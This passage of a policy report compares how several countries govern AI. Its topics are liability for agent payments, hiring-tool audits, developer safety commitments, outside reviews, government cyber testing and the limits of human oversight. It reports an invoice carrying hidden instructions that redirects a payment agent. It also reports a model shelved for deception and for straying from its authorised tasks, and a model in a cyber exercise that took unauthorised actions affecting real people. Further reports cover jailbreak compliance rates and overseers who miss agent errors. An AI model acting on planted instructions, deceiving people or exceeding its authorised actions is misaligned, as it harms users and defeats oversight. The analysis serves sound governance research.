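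Infrastructure can also do some of what regulation does. If the payment system has a spending limit, an agent cannot exceed it, whether or not its developer knows the guidelines. But a badly designed limit or a failed fingerprint check affects everyone who depends on the system, and a poor family may have no other way to collect its benefits.

### One agent and one bad payment

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to pay her plumber. The agent reads a fake invoice containing hidden instructions and sends the equivalent of $2,000 to a criminal. She had given the agent permission to pay bills but never saw this invoice.

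| Country | What might have stopped the payment | How she might get her money back |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Voluntary guidelines for business | A banking industry practice of compensating careful customers for unauthorised online withdrawals; a negligence claim |
| South Korea | Little in the AI Basic Act, since ordinary payments are probably not "high-impact" | Electronic finance law, which makes financial companies liable for hacking unless the customer was grossly careless |
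| Singapore | The agent framework's limits on tools and its human checkpoints, if the company adopted them | Central bank guidelines on unauthorised payments; her contract with the provider |
| United Kingdom | The bank's own fraud checks | A refund if the payment was unauthorised; since October 2024, reimbursement of up to £85,000 for many people tricked into paying |
| India | Spending limits in UPI, if the agent used them | Central bank rules that protect customers who quickly report fraud by a third party |

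If a criminal tricks a customer's AI agent into paying him instead of a plumber, her chances of recovering the money in all five countries depend more on payment law than on anything written about AI. That law mostly distinguishes between payments made by the customer and payments made by a thief, and this payment is neither. The bank can argue that she authorised the agent, and she can reply that she authorised it to pay a plumber. British law looks the most generous because it compensates many victims of both kinds of payment, but its rules are written for cases in which the criminal deceived a person rather than software.

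Japan has tried to deal with this kind of uncertainty without a new law. A study group has drafted a guide that uses hypothetical cases to show how existing civil liability law might apply to AI. Japan AI Safety Institute notes that courts are free to ignore the guide, but also that precedents take a long time to accumulate. A company can use the guide now to decide which precautions it needs, and a victim's lawyer can use it to argue that the company failed to take one.

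India and Singapore deal better with the practical problem of stopping the money from leaving. A UPI feature announced in October 2025 lets a customer set aside a fixed sum for a chosen merchant. An agent that could spend only from such a sum, rather than freely from her bank account, could not have paid the criminal.

### Guidance that companies can ignore

Companies can ignore guidance as easily as American developers can drop their voluntary promises. The best evidence that some do comes from Japan's government. According to the working group's outline, some companies did not cooperate with its inquiries under Article 16, even though Article 7 required them to. International reporting is also limited. By March 2026, 25 organisations worldwide had described their safety practices under the G7's voluntary reporting framework for developers of advanced AI.

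Supporters can reply that guidance has indirect force, because a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would do and a ministry can refuse to buy from a supplier that ignores it. They can add that Japan noticed the problem and proposed a narrow remedy within eighteen months, which is how the model should work. The reply is convincing for banks and hospitals, which depend on the state for their licences, but weaker for a foreign developer that sells nothing to the government. Among foreign developers, Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, while Google asked the group to avoid duties that apply before release.

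### How much leverage a dependent country has

A country that depends on foreign models may hesitate to enforce even its existing laws, because developers can withhold their models. Takshashila Institution notes that Meta and Apple withheld some features or models from the EU, a much larger market, citing regulatory uncertainty. Weak enforcement against foreign companies can also hurt domestic ones. SB Intuitions, an AI developer owned by SoftBank, warned the Japanese working group that if the rules did not reach foreign services, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan.

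The Japanese outline would cover any foreign service with enough users in Japan. It also aims for consistency with other countries' rules, which makes compliance cheaper. A developer that already reports incidents in California has little reason to leave Japan over a similar reporting requirement. Smaller states can also share expertise. In November 2024, Singapore signed agreements on AI safety with the UK and the European Commission, and the agreement with the Commission includes joint testing, according to Mondaq's comparative guide.

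These responses show that a dependent country can set conditions on how its banks, schools and ministries use a model. But they give it little say over whether developers build a dangerous model or when they release it. It relies mostly on the United States, the European Union, China and the developers themselves for those decisions, though a good testing laboratory gives it earlier warning of what is coming.

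### Whether culture makes some societies readier for AI

Surveys give little support to the common claim that Japan is at ease with robots because of Shinto, in which objects can have spirits, or because of the friendly robots in its comics. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants belonged to online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was hardly typical of any country, but one would expect this to make the results fit the stereotype better.

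The Japanese government justified its AI bill partly with surveys in which many citizens were anxious about AI and thought that it needed regulation, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2025). Attitudes to AI also vary within Asia. In a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, Indians were among the most willing to trust AI and the Japanese among the least.

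AI use also changes too fast for cultural influences such as Shinto and comics to explain most of it. In Japanese government surveys, the share of people in Japan who had used generative AI rose from 9.1% in fiscal 2023 to 26.7% in fiscal 2024. Better products, permission from employers and the example of friends are more likely causes.

The evidence is better for a narrower difference, in attitudes to social chatbots. Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) compared these attitudes in two studies with 1,659 participants in total. Compared with students of European background, students of East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more, relative to talking to a human, and were less uncomfortable with other people bonding with chatbots. Adults in China and Japan differed from adults in the United States in similar ways. A greater tendency to see human qualities in technology statistically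 accounted for the difference. Participants mostly judged imagined conversations, and their judgments may not predict how they would feel after a year with a companion chatbot.

This finding is not evidence of a general readiness for AI, since a person can find it natural to befriend a chatbot and still not want one to assess her loan application. It is also not a reason for a government to relax its rules on AI companions, because if people in Japan do bond with chatbots more easily, more of them may also come to depend on one.

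## Which rules make AI systems more trustworthy

The EU imposes legal duties, the White House collects promises from companies, Chinese officials examine services before launch, and a British government laboratory tests frontier models. Supporters of every national model say it leads to AI people can rely on. Each method could plausibly make AI safer, but there is little evidence on whether any of them does. Some of the best evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software.

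### What surveys of trust can show

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that societies should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. Suppose two hospitals use AI to look for tumours in scans, and one system misses 2% of the tumours while the other misses 10%. Patients see only a letter with their result, so they may trust both systems equally. A campaign that persuaded patients to trust the worse system would harm them.

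People who answer a national survey know even less than these patients. The question is usually about "AI", which might mean a chatbot, a driverless car or something from a film, and few respondents have seen an error rate for any AI system.

Trust nevertheless varies widely between countries. In an Edelman poll of five countries in late 2025, 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to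 regulate AI well and 47% did not.

China's 87% may be a sign that registration works, but people who have grown richer alongside new technology may also trust the next one more easily, and China's censors can keep an AI scandal out of the news. Some respondents may also be careful about what they tell a pollster. In surveys by Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. When respondents only had to say how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones, estimated support fell to between 50% and 70%. AI is a safer subject than the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

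Low trust in the West is just as hard to interpret. It could reflect bad products, a press that reports failures, or fear of losing a job. Germans live under the EU's AI Act and Americans have no comparable federal law, yet their trust in AI differs by only seven points in the Edelman poll. This suggests that attitudes to AI depend mostly on things other than regulation, though it is not a fair test of the Act, whose main duties had not started when the poll was taken.

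### New York's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

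For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers checked what the students found and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The study cannot show whether the other 95% were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, so two companies can use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Others may use no such software. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell a company that is breaking the law from one that the law does not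 cover. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The published audits also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market would fall short. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Companies have an obvious reason to withhold a bad ratio, since it would help a rejected applicant sue.

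By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Many lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, which can hide large differences in selection rates. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so that the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. If it also selected 10 of 50 people who did not state their sex, and all 50 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.73.

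Officials did not make up for these weaknesses. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the auditors called its hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department has since agreed to most of the changes the comptroller recommended.

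This is good evidence against legal duties that let companies decide whether they are covered and have regulators wait for complaints, but it doesn't show that legal duties fail in general. Nobody has shown whether New York's tools became more or less biased.

The EU's AI Act avoids some of these mistakes. Its test is wider than New York's, and most of its duties fall on the provider, which has access to the model and its training data. Inspectors will be able to start from the register, but it will not show which private employers use a tool, and providers of hiring tools assess themselves. French inspectors will probably find as little as New York's did if they are just as passive.

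### Promises that companies keep or drop

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

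Holding back a leading model is expensive, so this is fairly strong evidence that a company's own standards can affect its decisions without a law. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew the required result and the model's actual result. Waiting also turned out to be manageable for OpenAI because the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready in November.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In February, though, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the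 lead to less careful ones. This may well be right, but the same argument applied when Anthropic made the commitments.

The company abandoned a pause it had promised and later chose a voluntary delay. The promise was more useful to outsiders because they knew from it in advance what would make the company stop. The delay shows what Amodei thought in November but is little help in predicting what he will do when a competitor is ahead.

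A company that wants to keep its promises still has to be able to tell when a model is unsafe. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training has taught the model to pass such tests. If Cotra is right, a law that requires companies to keep the risk low has the same problem.

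### Reviewers from outside the company

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has gone further than most outside reviewers in checking a developer's claims. In a February 2026 report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic assessed, among other things, how far they could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's tests of this had become too easy to be useful, and that its assessment relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

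In its next report, a 186-page document released in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, as a security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They attributed less of the low risk to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's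 methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

This result is useful because it separates two reasons for calling a model safe. A model that is safe only because it is too weak to do much harm stops being safe when it improves, and these models improve every few months. A reader who saw only the agreed word "low" would miss this distinction.

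The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October, and that the company cannot veto their risk analysis.

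*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. The point about authority seems right, but the argument against METR's independence is weaker than it was when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since published two reviews that are unlikely to have pleased Anthropic.

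The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that needed pollution audits (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Some plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants went on to pollute less. The companies in the White House Accord, by contrast, are hiring their own auditors. Random assignment might achieve less in AI because misalignment is much harder to measure than pollution, but it would remove one reason for auditors to please the client.

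Singapore's AI assurance sandbox pairs companies with outside testers to examine a particular concern, such as hiring discrimination. Demand was strong enough that the government added an accreditation programme for testers, according to Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*. This shows that companies want testing, but it does not yet show that the tested products are safer.

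### What a government laboratory can find out

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Earlier networks had contained a weakness for the models to find. This one had no planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures for three OpenAI models:

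| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so its results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the simulation also had no security team watching for intruders, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

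A test like this can prove that a model is dangerous more easily than it can prove that a model is safe. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we know it can do the task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but it might have succeeded with different tools or more time.

Governments can still act on the result. The cyber security centre told organisations to reassess their defences now. Hospitals and power companies could also run the same kind of attack on copies of their own networks, and at $168 a run most could afford it. Officials can also use the result to check a developer's own rating. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal, and the institute's findings on both Astra models support that rating.

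But the rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, and the institute has no power to block a release. It tested the model from 10 to 13 November, only days before the launch. A government that could block a release would need a second test with the safeguards on, because the public's safety depends on the safeguards working.

Testing can cause harm. In 43 runs of an earlier exercise, the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice until it later changed it. The accident may have revealed more about trustworthiness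 than the planned test, which was meant to measure the model's abilities rather than whether it would act without permission.

### What Chinese approval selects for

Outsiders have tested several models from companies whose chatbots went through the Chinese filing process. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models on misuse as well as politics. When its staff used a common jailbreaking technique, wording requests to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%.

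These figures suggest that approval does not guarantee much resistance to misuse, but they don't measure the approved service. CAISI ran copies of the model on its own servers, and the public chatbot in China may have additional filters. China's assessment relies largely on whether a model refuses a set of test questions, but a model that refuses a plain question may still answer a disguised version of it.

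Approval seems to have more effect on models' political answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie refused about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. Some of the difference could come from Chinese training data, which censors have already shaped. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies worked hardest on the part of the assessment that officials care about most. Neither test compares the same model before and after approval, so neither isolates the effect of the process itself.

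### A study that could isolate the effect of the rules

No study has yet isolated the effect of a national model on how trustworthy AI is. Prabhakar and colleagues grade what policies provide on paper and do not estimate their outcomes. Countries with different AI rules also have different courts, incomes and companies. The same frontier models are on sale in most of them, and a developer that improves a model to satisfy the EU may improve it for everyone. A comparison between countries would then not show the benefit of the EU's rules. Laws can also change the data used to measure their effects. When New York's RAISE Act starts to require incident reports in January 2027, the number of recorded incidents will probably rise even if AI becomes no more dangerous.

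Hiring tools offer a better chance to test the effect of rules because the EU's duties on them start on a known date, 2 December 2027, and Britain has no equivalent. Researchers could buy access, as an employer would, to 40 tools sold in both places. Every month from early 2027 to the end of 2028, they would run the same invented applications through each tool. The applications would be in pairs that differ only in a sign of the applicant's sex or ethnic origin, such as a name.

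Suppose the gap in selection rates within these pairs falls from 8 percentage points to 5 in the EU, and from 8 to 7 in Britain. The estimated effect of the Act is then a reduction of (8 − 5) − (8 − 7) = 2 points. Subtracting the British change removes improvements that would have happened without the Act, if the EU and Britain would otherwise have followed the same trend. Comparing their trends in the months before December 2027 gives some indication of whether they would have.

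With selection rates near 50%, reliably detecting a two-percentage-point effect would take roughly 300,000 independent applications, or fewer if the pairs were closely matched. Nobody could send that many to real employers, but software can score them quickly. The number of tools is a tighter limit, because sending more applications to the same tool doesn't show how other companies responded to the law.

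The exemption for older systems is a bigger difficulty. A study of tools already on sale in December 2027 could find no effect simply because the law did not yet cover them. Comparing tools launched just before the deadline with those launched just after could also mislead, because companies choose their launch dates and the company with the most biased tool has the best reason to launch before the deadline. The researchers would have to follow covered and exempt tools separately, and record whether each company sells the same version in both places. They would also need an experiment on the managers who review the scores.

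This design would not work for frontier models, which come from few developers and are mostly released in a single version worldwide. Governments could instead vary how the checks are done, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat. Six companies are too few for an experiment, but each makes many claims about its models' safety. A regulator could randomly assign each claim either to an evaluator the company chooses or to one paid from a common fund. A third team could then recheck a sample from both groups without knowing which group each claim came from.

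## Whether required human oversight keeps people in charge of decisions

Governments with otherwise different AI policies tend to agree that a person should be able to overrule an AI system. The EU, South Korea and Colorado all have some version of this rule, as does China's policy on AI agents. The rule is based on the claim that people stay in charge of a decision as long as the law requires a competent person who understands the system and can override or stop it.

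A manager who reviews a hiring tool's recommendations may know something the data leave out, such as that a cashier has a gap in her CV because she spent a year caring for her father. The cashier can ask the manager for reasons, and a court can hold the employer to them. Lawmakers also don't have to predict every way a hiring tool could fail if somebody is there to notice the failures. But this works only if the person does notice them, and researchers have now tested many times whether people do.

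### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

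- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

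Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. It makes the provider responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In the earlier example, the supermarket in Lyon, not the company in Tallinn that made the tool, decides how many applications the manager must check before lunch.

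Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then let them obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A company might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each result, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

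China's and South Korea's data protection laws also let people refuse some fully automated decisions. The United States has no general federal equivalent, though Colorado will soon offer human review. California's privacy regulations, which will cover significant automated decisions from January 2027, are unusually clear about what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

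### Why overseers miss errors

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that they assumed, without evidence, that people could oversee algorithms. Green points out that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

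Green's examples show that people both defer too much to algorithms and overrule them in the wrong cases. Police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule defendants' risk scores, frequently to detain people whose scores favored release.

Later experiments have measured this deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Training does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44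 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained errors in three of six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice.

Both experiments included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who did not. The doctors who had the assessment were evidently not just copying it, perhaps because they could question the patient themselves. The supermarket's manager, by contrast, usually has only the application and the score.

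The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to her job, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

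The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. On their own, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. Advice can shift people's decisions in one direction even if they often ignore it. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice.

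The stakes in this experiment were a few euros, and the "job" was adding up numbers, so real recruiters might be more careful. They might also be less free to act on their own view of fairness, since participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests first. Participants also complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, which makes it hard to know when to overrule a tool.

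### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved on the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and did worse when the AI was better.

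The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure is based on far fewer results, and the effects varied widely between studies. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI gave explanations, which is some evidence against Green's view that explanations don't help. The researchers call these patterns exploratory.

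As AI overtakes people at more tasks, a human power to override it will often make decisions less accurate. This is a problem for Article 14, whose stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and rights, but less of one for someone who values human authority for its own sake. A minister can be in charge of a department whose officials know more than she does, as long as she sets its aims and can change its decisions for her own reasons.

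### Lost skill and misplaced blame

An overseer who stops doing the work may also forget how to do it. The evidence on this is mixed and comes mostly from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors in Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It found no significant loss of skill, but 13 doctors are too few to rule out a modest loss. Neither study followed doctors who had trained with AI from the beginning, though such doctors will eventually do the overseeing.

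Green's other objection is that oversight shifts blame from the people who build and choose a system to the officials who use it. Police in Detroit arrested a man after a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed, but also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers should have checked more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

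The AI Act helps prevent this because its duties and fines fall on companies and public bodies. But it does not stop an employer from dismissing the manager who approved a bad recommendation and then keeping the quota that left her no time to read it.

### Two hundred recommendations a day

Suppose the manager in Lyon checks 200 recommendations a day, 5% of them are wrong, and she catches 40% of the errors. She corrects four of the ten wrong recommendations and lets six through. The 40% rate is realistic, since in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted.

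In an eight-hour day she has 2.4 minutes for each recommendation. If the volume doubles, she has 1.2 minutes and may catch a smaller share of the errors. If the tool improves, errors become rarer, and people are worse at spotting rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students sorting images of blood cells missed 51% of the cancerous ones when these made up a tenth of the images, and missed a smaller share when they were more common. The table assumes, for illustration, that either change could halve her catch rate.

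| Situation | Errors per day | Share caught | Corrected | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Volume doubles, same attention | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Volume doubles, attention halves | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| Error rate falls to 1%, same attention | 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Error rate falls to 1%, attention halves | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The better tool helps applicants, since at most 1.6 errors a day get through instead of six. But in the last row, the manager reads 1,000 recommendations in a five-day week and corrects two, so almost none of the decisions depend on her, even though she still has full legal power over all of them.

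She can also overrule recommendations that were right. At the starting point 190 of the 200 are correct, so if she wrongly overrules more than four of them, about 2%, her review creates more errors than it removes. In the last row the limit is 0.2%. The experts in the *EduPanel* study wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. If the manager objected at the same rate and acted on each objection, she would add 19 errors a day while removing four.

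If one reviewer catches four of ten errors, a second who also catches 40%, independently of the first, would find an average of 2.4 of the remaining six. But the second reviewer would probably miss many of the same errors as the first. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven students was no better than one student at spotting the rarest cancerous cells, because the students shared the same bias.

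### Agents that act faster than people can review

When an AI only makes recommendations, a person sees them before anything happens. An AI agent can send messages, change files and spend money in the time a person takes to read one page. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Companies have mostly limited how long agents run without human intervention. In a survey of 86 deployed systems that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

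People can approve requests often without checking them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. At one point the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people pay less attention after approving many requests.

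More time does not always help, because an agent's mistakes may not show. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. A stop button is little use when nobody knows there is a reason to press it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that stopping an agent or rolling back its work may fail once the agent has done something irreversible.

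### Asking people for less, and making it count

One alternative is to require approval only for acts that are hard to undo, such as paying a new recipient or deleting records. Singapore's framework for agents already recommends this. Anthropic's usage data give it some support, since users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. People may have more to disagree with in a plan, but they probably also read one question about the whole task more carefully than the fiftieth question about a command. It is hard to decide which acts should require approval, because even sending an email is irreversible, and steps that are harmless individually can cause harm together.

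The manager could instead check a random sample of 20 recommendations a day, reading each full application thoroughly without seeing the score. After 20 working days she would have checked 400 and, if the error rate was 5%, found about 20 errors. That is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly two percentage points. The supermarket could use that estimate to decide whether to keep the tool, but the checks would not help a cashier whose recommendation was outside the sample.

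Green would move the main decision to an earlier stage. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its intended use in writing and show experimental evidence that staff can oversee it. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however good the oversight. This rightly puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. But Green designed the process for public bodies, and it is hard to imagine a public review of every supermarket's hiring software. Approval would also go out of date with each update to the algorithm, as a conformity assessment does.

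A right to a human decision protects the individual more directly, particularly if the person deciding has not seen the AI's answer. But people must know about the right and ask for it, usually after the harm has happened. The rejected cashier may need work this month and be unable to wait for a review. The right is most useful for decisions such as a benefit refusal, where a later correction can still restore most of what the person lost.

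Better design can also make ordinary review less of a formality. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received chatbot advice that contained errors in half the cases. Those who also saw a traffic-light rating of each answer's likely accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors were still relying partly on AI to decide when to distrust the chatbot.

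### How to tell real authority from nominal authority

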